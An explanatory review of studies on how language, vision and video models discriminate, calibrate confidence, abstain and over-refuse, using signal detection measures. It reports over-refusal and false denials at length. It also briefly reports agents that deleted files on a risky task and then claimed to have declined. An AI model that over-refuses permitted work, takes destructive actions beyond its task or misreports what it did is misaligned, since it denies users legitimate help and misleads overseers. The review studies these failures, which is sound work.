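A model can also do worse than chance, which bias can't explain, because moving a threshold doesn't change how the model ranks the texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. The models often gave more support to "AI" for human texts than for AI texts, and post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average. Yet simple classifiers that used the models' internal states could separate the texts well.

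On another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true, several raw models answered poorly even though their internal states distinguished true from false almost perfectly. Post-training corrected their answers. A change in d' after training can therefore mean that a model makes better or worse use of information it already had. A model whose d' falls may still register the dog but fail to report it.

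### Does caution explain the differences between models?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, used signal detection to find out whether some AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) are better at knowing when to stop or just more cautious. The test has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should complete one task and decline or query the other. In one pair, the first task is to copy a text file into an archive folder. The second adds an instruction to permanently delete everything in the parent folder, which a sensible assistant would question first.

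Declining counts as the "yes" response here, so a hit is declining a task that the agent should decline, and a positive c means the agent leans towards acting. If agents differed only in caution, they would all have about the same d'. Across 17 models, d' ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.23) to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.81 to 2.38). These intervals don't overlap, so caution alone can't account for the difference. Agents with similar discrimination can still differ in caution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had d' values of 1.78 and 1.73, but c was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus.

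Comparing successive models comes closer to showing what training does. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as DeepSeek V3.2 at telling which tasks to decline (d' was 1.32 against 1.27), but it leaned further towards acting (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76). As a result, it correctly declined 43% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 52.5%. Liu and colleagues say this is to be expected from training that rewards action. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the lean towards acting also grew. One weakness of the analysis is that it relies on an automatic judge's reading of what the agent said, so an agent that deleted the files and then claimed to have declined would count as having declined. Such cases made up only 2.6% of the runs on tasks that called for declining.

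### Believing the user or the video

Video models face a further obstacle because they receive only a sample of the frames. In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how nine video models respond when a user claims that one event came before another. They made two versions of each video with the events in opposite orders, so the same claim was true of one version and false of the other. They computed J, the rate at which a model accepted true claims minus the rate at which it accepted false ones.

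When the sampled frames missed both events, the two versions looked identical to the model, so it had to accept true and false claims equally often, and J was 0. InternVL3 accepted 59% of both, and Qwen3-VL accepted 97% of both. Training either model to doubt the user would increase its rejection rate for true and false claims by the same amount.

When the frames did include the events, five of the nine models could tell the order reasonably well if the user made no claim. Four of those five still accepted between 82% and 95% of false claims, and their J was between 0.05 and 0.12. The exception, InternVL3, accepted 77% of true claims and 26% of false ones, for a J of 0.51.

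Cao and colleagues conclude that the other four models have the evidence but give more weight to the user's word, and that teaching them to trust users less would only replace one kind of error with the other. Signal detection suggests that more scepticism might still help at least one of them, Molmo2. It accepted 99% of true claims and 87% of false ones, so its J is only 0.12, but its d' is about 1.2, not far below InternVL3's 1.4. If that d' is right, Molmo2's low J comes mainly from an extreme threshold, and more scepticism could raise it to about 0.45. But an error of one percentage point in the 99% would change the d' estimate considerably, just as LLaVA's estimate depended heavily on three answers.

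### Saying 50% to everything

Many models can also state how confident they are. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right: of all the statements it gives a 70% chance, about 70% should be true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the band:

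ECE = Σ (share of answers in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The Brier score is calculated from single items instead of bands. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives and *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. *CUAAudit* (2026) uses the Brier score to assess models that check the work of AI agents. It describes the score as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the statement.

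Consider three models judging statements, half of which are true:

| Probability the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to every statement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% to every true statement, 40% to every false one | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 90% or 10%, leaning the right way nine times in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The model that assigns 50% to every statement is perfectly calibrated, because half of the statements are true, but its answers give no information about which ones. The model in the second row separates true from false perfectly, yet has by far the worst ECE. Calibration and discrimination are different properties, so reporting only one can mislead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about text generation: a model that gives every possible string the same probability satisfies the paper's condition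 for calibration but captures nothing about the language.

The Brier score puts the three models in a sensible order, but it combines both properties. If the second model changed its 60% and 40% to 100% and 0%, its Brier score would fall from 0.16 to a perfect 0, although it would separate the statements no better than before.

Recent models' confidence is informative but inflated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions about images, and found all of them overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108, and its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The largest gap was almost 60 points.

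### Declining the right questions

Confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right. If it declines 30 at random, it will give about 49 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, so it makes fewer errors than the original 30, but the share of its answers that are wrong is still 30%. If it declines exactly the 30 it would have got wrong, it gives all 70 correct answers and no wrong ones.

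A risk-coverage curve shows where a model lies between these extremes. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Researchers rank the questions by the model's confidence and let it answer only the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. Risk falls as coverage shrinks if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and stays flat if confidence is uninformative. The curve depends only on the ranking, so a badly calibrated model can still have an excellent curve.

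Cao and colleagues report one point on such a curve for each video model they tested. Their method shows the model the sampled frames forwards and backwards. An answer based on the order of events should reverse, and if it doesn't, the method samples more frames or abstains. InternVL3.5 answered 63% of the videos and got nearly all of them right, while LLaVA-OneVision answered 47% and got 92% of those right. With one sample of frames and no option to abstain, both were right about half the time. The four models that couldn't read the order of events abstained on 87% to 94% of videos.

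Anyone using a model has to choose one point on the curve, usually by finding a confidence threshold that gives a target accuracy, such as 95%, on a sample. The same threshold can give accuracy below the target on the full set of questions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures how often this happens by drawing many samples, setting a threshold on each and checking it against all the data.

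Behavioural calibration, an idea from Kalai and colleagues, applies the same test to what a model does instead of the confidence it states. Someone sets a threshold *t*, and the model should answer if its chance of being right is at least *t* and decline otherwise. A scoring rule can make this the best policy: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

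*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The AA-Omniscience index, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and deducting only half a point would lower the threshold to 33%.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into two checks. A model should be correct on more than a share *t* of the questions it answers, and it should have been able to answer correctly less than a share *t* of the questions it declines. The second check catches false abstentions, but it requires making the model answer the questions it declined.

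A model can pass both checks without knowing which of its answers are right. Suppose it would get 60% of all questions right, and it answers every question when the threshold is below 60% and declines every question when the threshold is above 60%. When it answers, its accuracy is high enough to pass, and when it declines, the share of questions it would have got right is low enough to pass. Like giving every answer a confidence of 50%, this behaviour doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

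Wu and colleagues' third measure, gain, detects such a model. They divide correct answers by wrong ones across all thresholds, divide the result by the same ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. The model that answers everything or nothing has a ratio of 1.5 in both cases, so its gain is 0. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 had a gain of 0.207, and a much smaller model that Wu and colleagues had trained for calibrated abstention had a gain of 0.806.

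## Why would training teach denial instead of checking?

If the target answer in fine-tuning is usually "no", a model can match most of the targets by saying "no" without checking. Some reasons why training might teach denial follow from arithmetic alone. Others rest on experiments, mostly with small models, and in one case the link to training is still a guess.

### When most of the questions have false premises

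Suppose a blurred photograph contains a shape that might be a dog. Shapes like it turn up four times as often in pictures with a dog as in pictures without one, so the evidence favours a dog by 4 to 1. The chance that there really is a dog also depends on *s*, the share of questions in which the object is present. Bayes' rule gives:

P(dog, given the shape) = 4*s* / (4*s* + 1 − *s*)

If half the questions are about objects that are present, the chance is 0.80 and the best answer is "yes". If 90% of the questions have false premises, *s* is 0.1, the chance for the same photograph falls to 0.31, and the best answer changes to "no".

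A model tends to learn such proportions from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show why this happens in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. If the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, a simple adjustment would improve its training score, so training tends to correct them. Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses the same kind of score, so the argument should apply there too. This conclusion rests on a derivation rather than experimental evidence.

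A skewed mix also removes most of the benefit of checking. The example model in the previous section had a d' of 1.28. The table shows the best that such a model could do with different training mixes, assuming the same bell curves:

| False premises in training | Chance of a dog, given 4-to-1 evidence | Best accuracy using the evidence | Accuracy of always saying "no" | "Yes" to true items at best accuracy |
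|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 74% | 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 83% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.31 | 90.6% | 90% | 14% |

Using the evidence raises the score by 24 percentage points when true and false premises are evenly mixed, but by less than one point when 90% of the premises are false. In the second case, a model that only says "no" is already close to the best possible score, so further training can improve it very little.

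Strong evidence can outweigh the skew. If the picture favoured a dog by 99 to 1, the chance of a dog would still be 92% with 90% false premises, so we should expect the extra false denials to involve mostly small, blurred or half-hidden objects. The denials would be right on average if users asked about absent objects as often as the training set did. By the same arithmetic, training mostly on true premises would teach a model to say "yes".

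Some real training sets are heavily skewed. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one in all its refusal training. At that ratio, when the evidence is 4 to 1 that the model knows an answer, answering and declining are equally likely. HaloQuest's training set is more balanced, with false premises in about 38% of its questions.

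### When a wrong answer costs more than silence

Developers can also make a model cautious through the scoring rule in reinforcement learning. In behavioural calibration, someone chooses a confidence threshold and calculates the penalty for wrong answers from it. A developer might instead choose the penalty directly, so that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Answering then scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), a threshold the developer may never have calculated. With a penalty of 9, for example, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 90% confident.

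Similar arithmetic applies when the model must say "yes" or "no". If a fabrication is penalised nine times as heavily as a false denial, the model does best to say "yes" only when the object is at least 90% likely to be there. It should therefore answer "no" about the blurred dog, which is 80% likely to be there. A developer who balances the training set but penalises fabrications nine times as heavily should end up with the same denials as one whose training set has false premises in 90% of its questions.

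Such caution is right when errors do that much harm, as with the load limit of a lift, but it is a fault when the penalty doesn't match the use. Suppose a model trained with a penalty of 9 helps someone practise for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses about as much as a right one gains. The model withholds every answer it is 80% sure of, although each would gain the user 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

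Kalai and colleagues consider setting the penalty according to the likely harm, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They suggest stating the penalty in the question's instructions instead. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. If the instructions don't state a confidence threshold for answering, only a model that is always right can be best for everyone.

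A penalty also does little good if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because its best policy is then to answer everything or nothing. With a penalty of 3, such a model would decline every question even if it was right 70% of the time, while one with better self-knowledge would decline only when it was unsure. This follows from the scoring rule, and it has some experimental support. In the study of rewards for "I don't know" mentioned earlier, the size of the reward controlled how readily a model declined.

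### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so *k* and the threshold are both 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

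Kalai and colleagues compare two models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guesser scores higher on every test that counts only correct answers, so developers who choose between versions by accuracy will keep choosing it. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would change this, and want to change how the mainstream benchmarks are scored instead. The mathematics is simple and sound, but it is harder to establish that these incentives are the main reason hallucinations persist, because that depends on how developers actually select their models.

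If they are right, training against hallucination has to overcome a strong pressure to guess, and a model may still decline to answer too rarely afterwards. But this pressure doesn't prevent false denials, because "no" is also a guess on a yes/no test. Under accuracy scoring, a model that can't make out whether there is a cat on the lawn gets no points for saying "I can't tell". If it says "no", it gets half a point on average on a balanced test and 0.9 points if 90% of the questions have false premises. Accuracy scoring therefore rewards denial over abstention on a test made mostly of false premises.

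### When the targets contradict each other

Refusal tuning creates training targets from a model's answers by keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues found two ways these targets can conflict.

A model may represent two questions almost identically, yet answer one correctly and the other wrongly. The training data then keeps the answer to the first and replaces the answer to the second with "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. They looked for it in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by comparing each "I don't know" question with the questions that kept their answers. They counted two questions as nearly identical if the model's internal representations of them had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. They found many such pairs across models and datasets.

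They explain these pairs by arguing that the probability of the right answer can jump when the representation barely changes. The function they analyse is smooth, so the probability can't literally jump, but the explanation doesn't need it to, because questions just above and just below any line developers draw between known and unknown will get opposite training targets.

Contradictory targets alone don't explain why a model would decline too often, since they could just as well make it answer too often. The mix of targets probably matters, because a model should learn roughly the proportions it sees in a cluster of similar questions, and four out of five targets in these experiments were "I don't know". Even a balanced set might favor declining, because "I don't know" is always the same phrase while the correct answers all differ. Both explanations are conjectures that these experiments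 didn't test.

Training also changes what a model can answer, but the target answers stay the same. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict. To measure it, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on questions it already answered correctly from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Among the questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. In refusal tuning, these questions would still have "I don't know" as their target, so the model would learn to decline questions it was beginning to get right.

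The 69% figure probably overstates the problem because it counts a rise of any size, so the model may still have got many of these questions wrong. Only about 13% of the questions that started above one half rose, which suggests that some of the change was probabilities drifting towards the middle. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, 12% to 23% of the weak questions improved, depending on how much training the model got.

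Zhu and colleagues also filtered the conflicting questions out of the training set, which gives better evidence about cause. Their score stays at zero if a model loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Removing both kinds of conflict improved the score in all eight comparisons with ordinary refusal tuning, and removing either kind alone improved it in six. The conflicts therefore seem to make a model worse at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

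But the filtered training didn't make models decline less. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B's wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6% of all questions, and its correct answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3%. The share of correct answers fell in seven of the eight comparisons. So the experiment supports the claim that conflicting targets make a model worse at choosing what to decline, but it doesn't show that they cause it to decline too much.

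### "No" as a substitute for "I don't know"

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that a model tends to say "no" when it lacks the knowledge to answer a yes/no question. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on seven sets of questions. For each model, they sorted the questions by whether it knew the answer, had wrong beliefs about it or knew too little to answer.

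They then asked each question in two forms. One was an ordinary yes/no question, such as "Does the Danube flow through Vienna?" The other was a choice between two statements, such as "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube does not flow through Vienna". In each form, they calculated

*D* = accuracy when the truth is "no" − accuracy when the truth is "yes"

and defined the bias score as half of *D* in the yes/no form minus *D* in the choice form. A positive score means that a model leans further towards "no" when it has to use the word itself.

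When models lacked the relevant knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The bias was weaker when they had relevant knowledge, even if it was wrong. It had no clear connection with model size. GPT-4o, for example, showed more of it than the smaller Mistral-7B. Relabelling the answers as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" usually reduced the bias towards "no" in every model except Mistral. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that some models favour the word "no" however the question is phrased.

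Giving the models a text that contained the answer reduced the bias, though not completely. Allowing them to reply "Unanswerable" generally reduced it too, and showed that many of their "no" answers had reflected a lack of knowledge that they had no better way to express. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B lacked the knowledge to answer and whose true answer was "yes", it switched 94% of its "no" answers to "Unanswerable" but only 30% of its "yes" answers. The figures for GPT-4o were 62% and 34%.

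When Qwen could answer "I don't know," it did so even on questions it knew the answer to, replacing 60% of its correct "no" answers but only 9% of its correct "yes" answers. A developer who adds "I don't know" to a test or a training set may therefore trade false denials for false abstentions.

Asking the models to reason step by step usually made the bias worse. It consistently improved their scores when they chose between statements, but in the yes/no form the gains were small and some scores fell. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies a bias the model already has. If they are right, thinking for longer may not make a model check more carefully, although they tested only one simple way of prompting for reasoning, on models that are now old.

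Song and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training, and they leave the connection with training to future work. One possible link is that people who write false-premise questions often invent the things they ask about. Unfamiliar names in the training set would then tend to appear with the answer "no", and a model could learn to deny the existence of anything it doesn't recognise. It would then wrongly deny that a real but obscure village exists, just as it correctly denies an invented one. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by adding questions about real but obscure things to the training set.

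### What a model can detect about its own answers

Training can teach a text-only model when to decline only if something inside the model differs between its good and bad answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found such a difference for only some hallucinations. A model's answer that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland fills a gap in what the model learned. An answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago draws on a real association, since his name often appears alongside Chicago, but that association doesn't answer the question.

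Cheang and colleagues separated the two types by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence. They called a hallucination "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, along with 3,506 correct answers.

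They then trained simple classifiers to tell hallucinations from correct answers using the model's internal states. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did no better than guessing on associated hallucinations, with an AUC of 0.49.

Refusal tuning had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline 1,000 unassociated hallucinations while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of the unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of the associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of those and 23.5% of the unassociated ones.

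The model had learned to check whether it remembered much about the subject, not whether the answer was true. The training set was balanced, so a skewed mix can't explain why the model declined so many correct answers. The definition of the two types may explain it. The dividing line was the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must lie on the weak side of it, where they may look like unassociated hallucinations to the model. This is a guess, because Cheang and colleagues don't report which correct answers the model declined.

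Refusal tuning hardly reduces associated errors, which matters most for well-known subjects. About 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views were associated, compared with almost none on those with the fewest.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created misleading associations by inventing 20,000 people whose surnames predicted facts about them, such as birthplace. They varied the strength of this link, trained small models on some of these people, and taught the models to say "I don't know" about strangers. As the link grew stronger, the models declined fewer questions about strangers and also got fewer questions right about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth of that size. Since the researchers changed only the strength of the link, this is good evidence that the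 link causes the failure, at least in small models with artificial data.

Refusals made for different reasons may also involve similar changes inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that models decline because they lack the facts with questions they decline because an answer would be harmful. Each was paired with a similar question that the model should answer. In all six models, the internal state differed between the answerable and declined questions in much the same direction for both kinds of refusal, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79.

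The order of training also mattered. When Son and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests first and questions beyond their knowledge second, general ability and the number of correct answers fell substantially. The opposite order preserved both. Safety training might therefore make a model more likely to decline ordinary factual questions, but the experiment shows only that the order has an effect, not that the shared direction causes it.

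### Is hallucination a matter of incentives or of architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring can't cure hallucination. In their account, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only continues text according to patterns in its training data. Where those patterns are sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible because it can't tell a sparse pattern from a missing fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase that the model produces when a question resembles earlier examples of declining. Incentives can make the phrase more common but can't teach the model when it applies. If that were right, training alone could only teach a model a habit of declining.

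Their evidence comes from an external program that checks a model's answers against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. But such a filter would stop false answers whatever their cause, so its success doesn't show whether incentives or architecture produced them.

The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They deny only that such errors have to survive later training. To show that hallucination isn't inevitable, they describe a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov also recommend a database,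 so this example doesn't refute their position.

The experiments by Cheang and colleagues are more useful here, and they partly support each side. Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that "I don't know" corresponds to nothing inside the model. That is wrong for unassociated hallucinations, because the model's internal states separate them well from correct answers and refusal tuning can use the difference. The claim is close to true for associated hallucinations. A model can learn to detect that it has little information about Brenda Johnston, but if it strongly associates Obama with Chicago, it will probably need outside evidence to determine that he was born in Honolulu.

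## Do vision and video models say no more often after training?

A model that answers questions about pictures or videos can check its answers against them, and training could teach it to do so. But few researchers report how often their models answer "yes" and "no" before and after an intervention. The studies that report this include one training method that made models answer "no" more often and several decoding methods that made them answer "yes" more often.

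### More "no" after preference training

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) trained six open models on 30,000 pairs of answers using DPO, a form of preference training. Each pair has a correct answer and a copy in which GPT-4o changed only the part that matters, for example by giving the number of planes as six instead of four. The two answers have nearly the same length and style, so a model can't learn to pick the better one by its length, as it can with some earlier training sets.

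They then looked at the models' answers on NaturalBench, which pairs two questions with two similar pictures. Each question has a different answer for each picture, so the right answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Before training, the models clearly favoured "yes". Afterwards this preference was much weaker, and the models began to answer "no" more often than "yes". The shift was strongest in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

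Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning, but better perception can't explain why a model would say "no" to more than half of the questions. Half of the right answers are "yes", so better perception should bring the share of "yes" answers towards one half. A model that says "no" more often than that must be making more false denials than fabrications. A skewed training set can't explain this either, because the yes/no questions used in training had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

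We would need accuracy on the "yes" and "no" questions separately to know how much of the change was an improvement. Wadhawan and colleagues mark the wrong answers of each kind in a chart, but they describe the shift without giving figures for either, and their main results have one combined score per test:

| Model | NaturalBench | POPE (F1) | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 → 14.5 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 62.1 → 62.9 |
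| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 → 18.2 | 86.0 → 86.3 | 62.5 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 → 25.7 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 66.5 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 → 32.5 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 75.7 → 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 → 26.3 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 71.5 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 → 32.8 | 86.3 → 86.9 | 80.1 → 81.1 |

The NaturalBench scores are low because a group of four question and picture combinations appears to count as correct only when the model gets all four right. A model that always said "no" would score 0 on yes/no questions, but a new threshold alone could still produce these gains. The model in the earlier example, which says "yes" to 90% of true items and 50% of false ones, would get 20% of the groups right if its four answers were independent. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise this to 30% without changing its discrimination. That is a gain of about 10 points, while the largest in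 the table is 3.3.

CV-Bench is better evidence for improved perception because models have to count objects or judge which of two is closer to the camera, and a habit of saying "no" wouldn't help with either. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 69.7% to 72.7% on questions about distance from the camera and from 55.8% to 59.7% on questions about which object is closer to a third one. The smaller LLaVA improved at counting but got slightly worse at judging distances. The model that shifted most towards "no" probably did learn to see somewhat better, but it also shifted too far.

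Wadhawan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same six models on the correct answers alone. This lowered every model's NaturalBench score, with Qwen2-VL-2B falling from 24.3 to 15.1. The earlier gains must therefore have come from the contrast between right and nearly right answers.

### Video models that decline too much

A video model can correctly report that something is absent and still accept a question that presupposes it. In an example from *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly says that a video shows no cat, but names a breed when asked what breed the cat is. Telling models to say when a question couldn't be answered from the video didn't help much. With that instruction, a model with 72 billion parameters recognised only 7% of the unanswerable questions it had previously missed.

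Yoon and colleagues therefore trained three smaller models to decline unanswerable questions. They took descriptions of real videos, changed an object, an attribute or a relation between objects, and had GPT-4 write questions about the altered descriptions. They trained the models to reply that such a question is unanswerable and to explain why, which usually involves a denial such as "there is no cat". They used 30,000 of these questions and 30,000 answerable ones, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO.

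To find out whether the models became too cautious, they defined an excessive refusal score:

excessive refusal = correct answers that the model replaced with a refusal / all its correct answers before training

It covers only answerable questions. A second measure, the discretion score, is the share of previously missed unanswerable questions that the model now recognises. If declining counts as the "yes" response, these are roughly a false-alarm rate and a hit rate, and we can calculate d' from them:

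| Model and training | Discretion | Excessive refusal | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, fine-tuning | 66% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 59% | 14% | 1.31 |
| VideoChat2, fine-tuning | 85% | 25% | 1.71 |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 71% | 9% | 1.89 |
| VLM-RLAIF, fine-tuning | 67% | 10% | 1.72 |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 64% | 8% | 1.76 |

These d' values are probably too high, because the false alarms come only from questions the model had answered correctly, which are likely to be easier, but comparing the values is still useful. In VideoChat2 and VLM-RLAIF, DPO produced a less cautious model than fine-tuning did, with about the same discrimination. In Video-LLaVA, fine-tuning taught the model to decline but didn't teach it much about when to do so.

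Yoon and colleagues call the increase in excessive refusal a key limitation of their approach. This score is 0 before training by definition and can't fall, so some increase is almost unavoidable. It also doesn't count questions that the model used to get wrong and now gets right. For VLM-RLAIF, we can estimate the net effect from the other published scores. It answered about 150 of the 300 answerable test questions correctly before training, about 145 after fine-tuning and about 153 after DPO. So it declined some questions it could have answered but began to answer others correctly, and its total stayed roughly the same.

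The same calculation casts doubt on the worst figure in the table. Video-LLaVA answered about 144 answerable questions correctly before fine-tuning and about 155 afterwards. If it declined half of those 144 after fine-tuning, it must have learned to answer more than half of the questions it used to miss. That seems unlikely, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

Another reason for caution about the whole experiment is that the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different collections of videos, in both training and testing. A model could partly learn to recognise the style of the unanswerable questions instead of checking the video. Yoon and colleagues ran a second test with a new source of videos and 100 unanswerable questions written by people. Discretion scores fell to between 40% and 45% for the two models they tested. Fine-tuned Video-LLaVA recognised 43% of the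 unanswerable questions and declined 37% of the ones it used to answer correctly, so it barely distinguished between the two. With DPO, the figures were 40% and 12%.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a method without training. They split each question into simpler ones, such as "Is there a cat in the video?", and treated the question as unanswerable if the model said "no" to any of them. This worked better than doing nothing but clearly worse than training, and evaluation took six times as much computation. The improvement suggests that some failures happen because the model doesn't use information it already has.

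### Decoding methods that push towards "yes"

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is a popular way to reduce hallucination without training. The model processes the question twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy obscured by random noise. The method assumes that answers to the noisy picture show what the model would say from habit, and subtracts some of that habit:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the real picture − α × score with the noisy picture

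The number α sets the strength of the correction. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) checked how the model answers questions about the noisy picture. If the noise hides the dog on the lawn, the model tends to answer "no". Subtracting this answer makes "yes" more likely, whether or not there is a dog.

To test whether this could explain the method's success, they built two controls that make a model more likely to answer "yes" without improving its visual perception. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities.

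Yin and colleagues report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Since POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, these two figures are enough to work out the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d'. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two POPE sets, built from the COCO and GQA photo collections, are:

| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects affirmed | d' |
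|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COCO, random** | | | | | |
| No intervention | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| "Yes" to close calls | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |
| **GQA, adversarial** | | | | | |
| No intervention | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
| VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |
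| "Answer Yes if possible" | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% | 1.76 |
| "Yes" to close calls | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% | 1.69 |

On the COCO set, the model initially answered "yes" too rarely, so VCD made its answers more balanced and raised its accuracy. On the GQA set, the model already answered "yes" slightly too often, and VCD made it less accurate. d' did not rise in either case. VCD's extra correct answers on the COCO set came with almost four times as many fabrications, although VCD is supposed to reduce hallucination.

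The control that changes close calls beat VCD on the COCO set. Adding a single sentence asking this model to prefer "yes" raised accuracy by only half a point, less than VCD did. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same request raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD, which was designed to reduce hallucination.

Some published gains also come from removing randomness in how the model picks its answer. Researchers often test these methods with sampling, in which a model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a phone that wasn't there, so it would still say "yes" 8.8% of the time. VCD includes a rule that rejects options much less likely than the best one, so in this example the model would always say "no". Yin and colleagues tested this rule alone with sampling on the three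 GQA sets. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while the whole method raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. On two of the three sets, the rule accounted for nearly the entire gain.

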